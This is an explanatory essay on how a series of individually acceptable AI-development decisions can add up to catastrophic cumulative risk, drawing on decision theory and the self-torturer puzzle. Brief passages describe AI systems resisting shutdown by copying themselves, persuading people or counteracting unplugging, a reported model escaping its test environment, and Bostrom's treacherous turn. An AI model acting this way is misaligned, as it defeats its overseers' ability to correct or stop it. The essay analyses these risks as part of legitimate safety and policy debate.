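# Path Dependence in Decisions to Reduce AI Risk

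## What the claim says and which decisions it concerns

AI companies and governments repeatedly have to choose between acting now against the risks of advanced AI and going ahead and reconsidering later. Acting might mean delaying the training of a model or passing a law, and it always means giving up something, whether revenue, a lead over rivals or political support. These decisions are path dependent because each one can change the next. The claim is that a company or government can decline to act every time, for reasons that look good enough every time, and so arrive at a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction, that it would have refused if it had seen the whole series of decisions at the start.

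### The checkpoints argument

The claim is a reply to a familiar argument for optimism, that people would have several chances to stop AI before it could destroy humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version in 2018, in a book extract published by Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, and that the way to deal with it is simple: "Don't build one."

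In 2023, three academics in Montreal and a Google vice president developed the idea in more detail in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues). They argued that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and data centers, and that a hostile AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran themselves. In their view, building such an economy would be a long process, and each major step would be a "natural checkpoint" for human intervention. They also saw checkpoints in any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction and in the building of data centers.

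In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Stockholm conference that people would notice computers turning on them and start switching the computers off, according to Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears*. By December 2024 he was giving advice instead of a prediction. Once a system can improve itself, he said in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", and people must make sure that the AI cannot counteract the attempt.

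Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out formally. It concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after its development had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shutting it down if it becomes a threat.
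3. At any checkpoint they encounter, people have an opportunity to intervene.

The conclusion is that people are able to prevent the catastrophe by deciding well at these points.

Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. Such a machine could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to shut it down. These abilities follow from the definition of superintelligence and are not evidence about any existing system. They have more faith in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, but that checkpoint works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it holds off. People may not recognize the danger, because large models have shown abilities that nobody predicted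 and the tools for inspecting their inner workings can give plausible but wrong explanations. Developers may not all hold off either, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. That evidence is somewhat weaker now, since Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training in 2026, OpenAI after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

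The argument also has a simpler gap, which would remain even if people recognized every danger and all cooperated. Premise 3 is that people have an opportunity to intervene, and the conclusion is that they are able to. The optimist needs to show that somebody will in fact intervene, which requires another premise, such as "at one checkpoint at least, the people in charge will use their opportunity in time". Pinker's advice not to build the machine is sound, but it is not a prediction that nobody will build it.

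The existence of later checkpoints can even become a reason to pass the current one. At the first of five checkpoints, a developer can truthfully say that four remain, and at the second, that three remain. This reasoning fails only at the last checkpoint, but real checkpoints are not numbered, so a developer may not know which one is last. Richards and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they argue that extinction need not be a global priority yet, because people will know in advance when the risk is becoming credible. They do want people to use the checkpoints, and write that if governments were building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, everyone should do everything possible to stop them. But people at the next checkpoint can sincerely make the same argument for waiting until the one after it.

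### The claim in three parts

A few definitions make the claim precise. A *decision-maker* is a person or body able to reduce AI risk by its own choice. A *mitigation* is any act that lowers the risk from AI at some cost. A *step* is one occasion on which a decision-maker either mitigates or goes ahead. A reason for going ahead is *locally acceptable* if it looks sufficient when one considers that step alone. The claim then says that the following can all be true together:

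- At each step, the decision-maker could mitigate.
- At each step it declines, and has a locally acceptable reason for declining.
- The refusals together lead to an outcome that the decision-maker would have rejected, had it seen the whole series in advance.

This claim is about what can happen. How often it happens is an empirical question, and every refusal in a long series may be right if the risk was small.

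How much any one decision-maker could achieve by acting is disputed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that the odds of AI development going badly are fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose, and that the right choices can make it "very small". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary too. If Lifland is right, a company acting alone can lower the risk, but not to a level it would accept. The claim can still hold, since it requires only that mitigation would have helped, but it matters less when the decision-maker controls a smaller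 share of the risk.

The requirement of a locally acceptable reason is deliberately easy to meet, since the reason only has to look sufficient at the time and may be wrong. The requirement excludes the executive who buries a bad test result or goes ahead knowing that no decent reason exists. Such executives are dangerous, but explaining their decisions doesn't require a theory of path dependence.

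The claim also does not cover someone who takes a large risk deliberately. Suppose a chief executive works out that the company's whole program carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster and judges the benefits worth it. That may be a terrible decision, but it is a single decision made with the whole series in view, and the executive did not drift into it.

Most people in the debate seem to reject the outcome. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks that gradual development and countermeasures will keep catastrophic risks manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about forecasts and causes, such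 as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests have strong reasons to say that extinction is unacceptable, so this is weak evidence about what anyone would do under pressure. Amodei believes that safe AI is possible and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A decision-maker who says this has named an outcome it rejects and made stopping depend on a change of belief. According to the claim, there may never be a single step large enough to change that belief.

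### Who decides, and what they can do

The definition of a decision-maker includes the leaders of AI companies, their boards, regulators, legislators and heads of government. It leaves out most people who worry about AI, such as researchers, who can resign in protest but cannot stop a training run by doing so.

Anthropic, for example, mitigated in November 2026 by putting off the pretraining of its next model (the first and longest stage of training) until January at the earliest. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei, the CEO, said the company wanted better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and better alignment (a closer fit between the model's behavior and what its makers intend). StanislavKrym reproduced his explanation in *Amodei Declares That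 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which gives some idea of how much time a company can lose to its competitors by mitigating.

Boards can overrule a company's managers, at least on paper. Delaware made the authority of the Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's nonprofit board a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025. The committee may require mitigations, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). This unusual power suits the problem because it lets the committee refuse a step that is acceptable under the rules for judging single steps. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter,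 told Fortune (2025) that it could request delays until certain mitigations were in place, but he cited confidentiality in declining to say whether it had ever halted a release. Outsiders therefore can't confirm whether the committee has used its power.

California in 2024 is an example of a government that went ahead. The legislature passed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom feared that the bill would burden the state's AI companies and hinder innovation, and argued that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialized ones that might be just as disruptive. A reasonable person could hold any of these views, so the veto is a clear case of a step with locally acceptable reasons. The veto alone does not show whether a harmful series exists, because the reasons may also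 have been correct.

Several decision-makers often have power over the same step. A company's leaders, its board and its government might each be able to hold back the same model, and each can rely on the others to stop it later if necessary.

### An early version of the idea

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described such a series before today's AI companies had built anything that called for it. In his scenario, AI systems gradually take over the running of trains, cars and military vehicles. Accidents happen, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic and a drone firing on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to poor judgment by the machines, so engineers build smarter machines, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude from the data that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." Then a research group develops a generally intelligent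 AI that can improve itself. The group tests it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the outside world, and the AI behaves better as its intelligence grows.

By this point in Bostrom's story, anyone who still objects is in a weak position. Earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong, smarter systems have so far been safer, and large industries and scientific careers depend on them. The sandbox results are as good as they could be. The researchers let the AI out, and catastrophe follows, because past a certain point greater intelligence makes the system more dangerous. The story is invented, so it doesn't show how likely such a reversal is, but it does show that the three parts of the claim are consistent with one another: the researchers could have kept the AI in its sandbox, they had evidence for letting it out, and nobody wanted the result.

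### Path dependence and repetition

Hardly any of the objector's difficulties existed when Bostrom's story began. The good safety record, the industries and the careers all resulted from earlier decisions to go ahead. This is an example of path dependence, in which earlier decisions change the options people have later, the downsides of those options, or what people believe, so the outcome depends on the history.

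Path dependence differs from repeating a mistake. A driver who never wears a seat belt repeats a mistake, but the belt will be as easy to fasten tomorrow as it was today. When a city builds its suburbs around the car, each new road and distant housing estate makes it more expensive to choose railways later. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a newcomer handed the tenth decision would face the same decision as the person who made the first. In AI development, the newcomer may well face a different one. The company may have taken on debts and customers in the meantime, which changes its costs. It may have published a model's weights, which nobody can recall, so it has fewer options. It has also seen nine steps pass without disaster, which may change its beliefs about the risk.

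Repetition alone can add up to a large risk, so a large total doesn't prove path dependence. In practice, path dependence may make a series of decisions harder to stop the longer it runs, while someone who is merely repeating a mistake can stop just as easily at any time.

Path dependence may also make stopping easier. Amodei argues that safety practices spread between companies in a "Race to the Top". Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. If so, one company's mitigation makes later mitigation easier across the industry. The evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with a stake in the story, but the mechanism is plausible, and path dependence is not defined as a push toward danger.

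### Three neighboring claims

Some writers argue that the harms themselves accumulate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many AI-driven disruptions could weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes collapse, and work on "gradual disempowerment" describes a similar slow loss of human influence. In these accounts, possibly no one was ever in a position to stop the damage. The claim about decisions instead concerns an accumulation of refusals by someone who was in that position, and there may be no damage until the final step.

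The claim could come true even if there were only one AI developer, staffed by conscientious people and without rivals. It is therefore different from the common argument that somebody reckless will build the dangerous system however careful everyone else is, which is the worry behind Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about cooperation. If that argument is right, a careful decision-maker can achieve less and has a ready reason for going ahead.

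The claim also doesn't require an AI that deceives its overseers. Bostrom's scenario is best known for the "treacherous turn," in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to strike. Such deception would make the problem worse because it would corrupt the evidence that each step relies on. But Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly, and gave the example of an AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time, it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI concealed nothing before that discovery, but its good record was still a poor guide to what it would do next.

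## How acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable risk

Suppose an AI company takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The company could truthfully call each step 99% safe, but its chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The *cumulative risk*, the probability that at least one step leads to catastrophe, is therefore 39.5%.

If step 1 carries a risk p₁, step 2 a risk p₂, and so on up to step n, then

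cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where each p is the risk of that step given that no catastrophe has happened before it.

Limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the total risk unless something also limits the number of steps. If each step carries a 1% risk, the total risk passes 50% at step 69 and keeps climbing toward 100%. To keep the total risk of 50 equally risky steps to 5%, a company would have to keep the risk of each step to about 0.1%. If the steps never end, the total risk stays well below 100% only if later steps become safer fast enough. For example, if the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before it, the total risk never reaches 2%.

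*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, suggests a cap of this kind, under which the US government could require each leading AI company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month. It supposes, for the sake of example, that going at full speed from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that regulation could cut this to around 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk every month for 18 months would create a total risk of about 42%, which is consistent with that estimate. But if the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months and every company used its full allowance, the total would be about 60%. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance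 of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

The total risk can also be far below what a cap would allow, so the cap alone is a poor guide to it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model on the same figures, with a cap of about 4.9% a month for all companies together. Thirty months spent exactly at that cap would mean a 77% chance of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, developers spend a year on safety research before continuing, and the total is only 8%, because the monthly risk reaches the cap only at the very end.

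AI companies rarely state how much total risk they would accept. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), their safety frameworks (published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards) concentrate on when to accept individual risks, and criteria for accepting all the risks together are often missing or only implied. That finding is about different kinds of risk at one time, but a company that has no limit on total risk for a single decision is unlikely to have one for a series of decisions.

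### When the risks are linked

Multiplying 0.99 by itself is correct only if getting through one step is no evidence about the risk of the next. In AI development, the risks of different steps probably share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that current training methods are harmless and an even chance that every step using them carries a 2% risk. Before the first step, the average risk per step is still 1%. Over 50 steps, the cumulative risk is 64% if the methods are dangerous and zero if they are harmless, which averages 32% instead of 39.5%. In the extreme case, where a fatal flaw would cause a disaster at the first step or never, the total risk for all 50 steps is just 1%.

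For a given risk per step, the total risk is lower when the risks share causes. But shared causes also mean that one wrong belief can make every estimate too low. In Gan's model, the shared unknown is how much protection a month of safety research provides. If it provides less than expected, every later AI model is more dangerous than planned.

Shared causes weaken the checkpoints argument, which assumes that repeated chances to intervene add up in the same way as repeated risks. If people had an independent 50% chance of intervening at each of five checkpoints, there would be only about a 3% chance that they intervened at none of them. If whatever keeps them from intervening at the first checkpoint also keeps them from intervening at the others, that chance rises to about 50%.

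### A worked example

Suppose step t carries a risk of catastrophe of 0.5% × t, so the first step carries 0.5%, the second 1%, and so on. A step that goes well brings a gain of 1, which the decision-maker keeps. A catastrophe brings a loss of 40 and ends the series. The decision-maker can stop at any point without risk.

These numbers are invented, but a steadily rising risk is a fairly mild assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a version of its model in which extinction risk rises by equal amounts while the economy grows exponentially, and describes this as more conservative than an earlier formula. The assumption that stopping is safe is more generous. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of continuing to use an existing one, and a pause removes only the first.

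A planner who maximizes expected value takes a step if its expected gain exceeds its expected loss. The two are equal when (1 − p) × 1 = p × 40, where p is the probability of the loss, which gives p = 1/41, or about 2.44%. The planner therefore takes step 4, which carries a 2% risk, but stops before step 5, which carries 2.5%. By then the planner has accepted a cumulative risk of 4.9%.

If the loss from a catastrophe is 10 instead of 40, the break-even risk rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The same planner then continues through step 18, which carries a 9% risk. By then the cumulative risk is about 59%.

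| Stop after step | Risk of that step | Cumulative risk | Expected value if catastrophe costs 40 | Expected value if catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 4.9% | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 4.5% | 20.4% | 0.05 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 5.0% | 24.4% | −0.8 | 6.5 |
| 18 | 9.0% | 58.6% | −10.0 | 7.6 |

When a catastrophe counts as a loss of 40, a decision-maker can go slightly too far and still be better off, on average, than one who never began. Stopping after step 9 loses nearly all the plan's value but leaves a very small average gain. From step 10 onward, the average result is worse than never beginning.

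If a planner considers a catastrophe only ten times as bad as an ordinary gain is good, accepting a 59% chance of it is not an error, since the planner saw the total risk and chose it. One may find those values appalling, and ten ordinary gains is a strangely low figure for human extinction, but that is an objection to the planner's values.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Economists have found that ordinary assumptions can justify accepting a large total risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly risk of killing everyone, where the only choice is how long to use it.

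How long society should keep using the AI depends on how much people would give up for another year of life. Jones puts this at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is larger than this multiple. With 10% growth and 1% risk, the ratio is 10, so it is worth starting. The multiple rises as people get richer, because their lives become more valuable to them relative to further growth, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

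How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people would have to become 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative risk of one in three. If the value of extra money falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only 5 and the AI should never run under either assumption.

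Jones acknowledges that the yearly risks are "completely made up", so it would be unwise to read the one-in-three figure as advice. The figure is useful for showing how much depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

Longer lives also raise the acceptable risk considerably. In a second version, with a single risk taken at the start and the risk-aversion coefficient at 2, the largest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if the AI would also halve the ordinary death rate. Jones leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer first, and treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would dispute. An economist can also accept a large risk in principle and still favor substantial mitigation. Later work by Jones, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarizes, estimates that it is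 worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

### Why a careful planner cannot drift

Neither Jones's planner nor the planner in the worked example is ever unpleasantly surprised by the total risk. One can show that this holds much more widely by using *backward induction*, which means solving the last decision first and then working back to the present.

In the version where a catastrophe means a loss of 40, every step from step 5 onward loses on average, so the planner will stop after step 4, and the value of what remains is zero. Step 4 offers a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 40, so it is worth 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18. Step 3 offers a 98.5% chance of gaining 1 and reaching step 4, worth another 0.18, and a 1.5% chance of losing 40, so its value is 0.985 × 1.18 − 0.015 × 40, or about 0.56. The same calculation gives 1.15 at step 2 and 1.94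 at step 1.

None of these values can be negative, because the planner can always stop and get zero. The plan as a whole is therefore at least as good as never starting. The planner also knows at step 1 where it will stop, and at step 5 it will still want to stop there.

The economist Paul Samuelson proved a related result in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). Samuelson had offered some lunch companions a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One colleague refused the single bet but offered to take a hundred of them. Samuelson showed that this is inconsistent for anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would refuse the last toss, and so the one before it, and so on back to the first. Samuelson added that the reverse holds for bets small enough to be worth taking singly, so someone who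 would accept one such bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to should also accept the whole series.

Pruss (2022) points out that accepting every bet in an infinite series of favorable bets can be disastrous. For example, a gambler who repeatedly stakes all their money on a 60% chance of tripling it finds each bet favorable but is certain to go broke eventually. AI development will not involve infinitely many decisions, but people who never ask when they would stop are in a somewhat similar position.

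The argument also holds under uncertainty. A planner who expects to learn more along the way can plan to stop if the news is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* cites a 1967 proof by I. J. Good that someone who maximizes expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. Even path dependence is harmless to this planner, because if going ahead today will make stopping harder next year, the planner counts that against going ahead.

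The argument does need several conditions. There must be a single decision-maker, whose preferences are stable and consistent, whose probabilities are accurate, who has every cost in view and who is able to plan. If all of them hold, nobody can lead that decision-maker step by step into a series it would have rejected at the start. The claim about AI therefore needs at least one of them to fail, and there are five main candidates:

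- The decision-maker judges each step only by the risk it adds, so that in the worked example every step looks like just another 0.5% and there is never a reason to stop.
- It keeps putting off a mitigation that it sincerely intends to carry out.
- It misreads a run of safe steps as proof that the next one is safe.
- It ignores costs that appear later, such as the growing difficulty of stopping.
- Several actors share the decision, and each expects the others to go ahead anyway.

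### Consistent preferences are harder than they look

Philosophers have studied these failures under the name "dynamic choice". *Dynamic Choice* (Chrisoula Andreou, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes cases where a series of choices serves a person badly even though each one seems to serve them well.

The best-known example is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. But he would be in agony at the high settings, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million.

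The self-torturer is informed and his preferences are stable, but they run in a circle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, and yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Backward induction requires preferences that rank the outcomes from best to worst, and his do not. Andreou argues that a community can be in the same position even if its members have no conflicts of interest. It can value both its health and luxuries that pollute, and find that one more month of pollution never makes a noticeable difference.

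An AI developer is like the self-torturer only in some respects. The self-torturer cannot feel a small increase in current, but a developer with a decent estimate of the risk can calculate how much an extra half a percent matters. The comparison fits better for developers who have no such estimate and treat a risk too small to notice as no risk.

Vague goals cause similar trouble. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman use the example of writing a good book. No single hour of work is necessary, and the writer would often reasonably prefer to do something else, but a writer who does something else every time will never write the book. "Developing AI safely" may be a goal of this kind. A company can still reach it after skipping almost any one test or delay, but not after skipping all of them.

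Philosophers disagree about how to keep acceptable steps from adding up to an unacceptable result. Michael Bratman thinks that a rational person adopts a plan and sticks to it, partly to avoid regret later. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that no particular plan is necessary, as long as the person stops somewhere acceptable. Their view seems right for someone who browses the web instead of finishing a memo, because that person knows the deadline, but it is less reassuring when nobody knows which stopping points are still acceptable.

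### Three cases that look alike from outside

If a company followed the worked example to step 18 and that step ended in catastrophe, an outsider who saw only the list of its decisions could not tell which of three things had happened.

The company may have made a sound gamble that ended badly. It put the loss from a catastrophe at 10, knew that the total risk was 59%, and accepted it. It would have refused if it had known the result, but that is true of any losing bet. To judge whether a decision-maker would have rejected a series of steps, we must look at the risks as they stood at the start, not at the outcome.

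The company may instead have put the harm at 40. In that case, it would have stopped after step 4 if it had planned ahead, but it continued because each further step seemed acceptable at the time. The series was worth about −10 by the company's own values. Only this case fits the claim about drifting into catastrophe.

The remaining possibility is that the series was good for the company and bad for everyone else. Suppose the company and the public gain equally from each success, but in a catastrophe the company loses 10 and the public loses 40. The same 18 steps are then worth 7.6 to the company and −10 to the public. The company's reasoning contains no mistake, but the company bears only part of the harm. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modeled this problem. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reports their finding that society may do best to adopt a transformative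 technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them.

It is unclear who would be too willing to take risks. Under Jones's assumptions, rich people should accept less risk for the sake of growth than poor people because they already live well, so wealthy executives should be cautious. But executives may also receive an unusually large share of the gains.

These cases need different remedies. Showing a company the cumulative risk will change its course only if it would have rejected that risk. A company that has already accepted the total will need an argument about values, and one that leaves others to bear the losses will need a law or some other outside pressure. The best evidence of which case applies would be a figure, written down at the start, for the total risk the company was willing to run. Without one, a company that drifted into the risk can say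 afterward that it had accepted it all along.

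## Judging each step only by the risk it adds

Warren Quinn's self-torturer takes $10,000 each time he lets an electric current rise by an amount too small to feel. He goes wrong by comparing each setting only with the one before it. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint of the 1990 original, the man begins each week by trying out different settings, and the dial then returns to where it was. He can therefore learn in advance how bad setting 1,000 is. Reaching it takes 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

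The case for taking the money is as good at setting 999 as at setting 0, so he would never stop if he followed it. White (2017) finds it plausible that a thousand imperceptible increases could add up to agony, because the pain would be constant.

### Whether a step too small to feel can be wrong

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue that Quinn's reasoning fails. Tenenbaum and Raffman summarize this argument in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* before criticizing it. Suppose the man describes each setting many times during his trial periods, using phrases such as "slightly painful" and "moderately painful", and someone keeps count. The lowest and highest settings will get very different descriptions, so some neighboring settings between them must have different counts. He might call one setting slightly painful 96.3% of the time and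 the next one 96%. He cannot feel that difference on any single occasion, but it is evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average. If he cares about pain, he should weigh this extra average pain against the money, and at some setting it will outweigh the value to him of another $10,000.

Arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If he would give up $10 million to escape setting 1,000, then he values avoiding the pain at more than $10,000 per setting on average, so at least one step must have added pain that he values avoiding at more than the $10,000 he received. This assumes that he can put a dollar value on the pain at every setting, which his circular preferences seem to rule out.

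To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 96.3% and 96% at the usual 5% significance level, he would have to describe each of the two settings about 64,000 times. An effect can be too small to show up in any test a person would bother to run and still be terrible when repeated a thousand times.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, which would make his descriptions on other days irrelevant. They add that the puzzle remains even if each step hurts slightly, since most people would accept a large sum for a faint ache but refuse any sum for permanent agony. Arntzenius and McCarthy answer that each further payment means less to him as he gets richer, so he will eventually refuse one. But he might already wish he had never started by then, and larger payments could delay his refusal further.

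Their best objection uses smoking as an example. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small chance of causing a cancerous mutation and gives the same pleasure. The choice is then identical every time, so there is no cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure. Standard decision theory seems to allow a person with stable preferences only two policies, never smoking or always smoking. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit to avoid running too large a risk.

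Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even though no single action in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". The self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable, but he doesn't have to stop at any particular setting. They add that the same step can be right on its own. In their example, researchers offer Barry, who has chronic back pain, $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Barry may take the money, even if he is already in as much pain as a self-torturer would be at the point where he should have stopped.

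Quinn answered that the man should pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too strict. If he plans to stop at setting 25 and instead stops at 26, he is richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. That argument seems correct for setting 26, but he could repeat it for 27 when he gets there.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson doubts that vague goals call for a new theory of rationality. Many of them may be examples of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case for a new theory fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

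All sides in this dispute agree that the self-torturer should stop before the end, but they disagree about whether some particular step must have been the mistake. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, investigators of an AI catastrophe might examine every release and find none that was unreasonable by itself.

### From electric current to AI releases

Chrisoula Andreou compares the self-torturer with a polluting community in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) connects the puzzle with an example from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines taking a gas-guzzling car out for fun. The drive gives some pleasure and does no meaningful harm to the climate by itself. Numerical limits only partly solve the problem, because the reasons for choosing a number are often too vague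 to rule out a slightly higher one.

AI companies have the same difficulty with words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of research on AI risks and ways to manage them, describes a typical safety commitment in which a developer promises to add safeguards if a model can "meaningfully assist novices" in creating and deploying weapons of mass destruction. If each new model helps novices only slightly more than the last, there may never be one that counts as the first to help them meaningfully.

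But some steps in AI are easy to notice. According to the same report, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold. They responded with stronger safeguards. The self-torturer never gets such a signal from a single step, but a developer who does has a clear occasion to stop. The puzzle therefore explains a developer's behavior only between such signals.

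In other ways the self-torturer is better off than an AI developer. He can try setting 1,000 before he decides about setting 1, whereas nobody can try out a model that does not exist yet. He can also tell from his pain how far he has gone. A developer who has just taken a 10% risk of catastrophe and been lucky may feel no different from one who took no risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker is a closer match, because he faces a chance of harm rather than gradually increasing pain. But the risk from each cigarette stays the same, while the risk from AI may rise as models improve. A rising risk makes the problem easier in principle, because at some point even a single step is no longer worth taking.

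The self-torturer's error could therefore occur in AI even if every increase in risk were noticeable, as long as people judged each release only by how much worse it was than the last one.

### Where marginal risk came from

In AI policy, a model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to what already exists, as opposed to the total risk. People measure it against a *baseline*, the existing state of the world. The term "marginal risk" became prominent in the debate on open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so the developer cannot recall them or monitor their use. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, describes an early policy brief that urged people to compare open models with closed models or with older technologies.

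*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a procedure. An analyst first names a threat, including who would carry it out and how, and then describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst next presents evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily new defenses could deal with the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six could show by itself that open models had made the world more dangerous, though this did not make the studies wrong.

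The procedure can lead to very different conclusions for different threats. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let non-experts use an ordinary laptop or phone to make them of a person they chose.

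Such judgments can go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws. By the time of the 2026 international report, AI agents were finding previously unknown flaws. That helps defenders too, but anyone relying on the 2024 judgment would need to check it again.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their method is not a complete guide to whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks, and that it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover. Their method is therefore of little help in assessing the catastrophes that most worry people who want AI development to slow down.

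According to the 2026 report, some companies now also define their risk tolerance (how much risk they are willing to accept) in terms of a new model's marginal risk. There is no established way for anyone outside the company to check a decision made on this basis before the model is released.

### What happens when the baseline moves

Resetting the baseline after every release can lead an evaluator to approve steps whose full risk is too high. In the worked example with a gain of 1 per step, a loss of 40 and a risk of 0.5% × t, a planner who considers the full risk of each step stops after step 4. An evaluator who considers only the increase in risk approves step 5, because the extra half a percentage point adds an expected loss of only 0.2, far less than the gain of 1. The increase is the same at every later step, so the evaluator approves those too.

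| Step | Increase over the previous step | Full risk of the step | Expected value of the step | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 points | 2.0% | 0.18 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 2.5% | −0.03 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 5.0% | −1.05 | 24.4% |
| 16 | 0.5 points | 8.0% | −2.28 | 50.3% |
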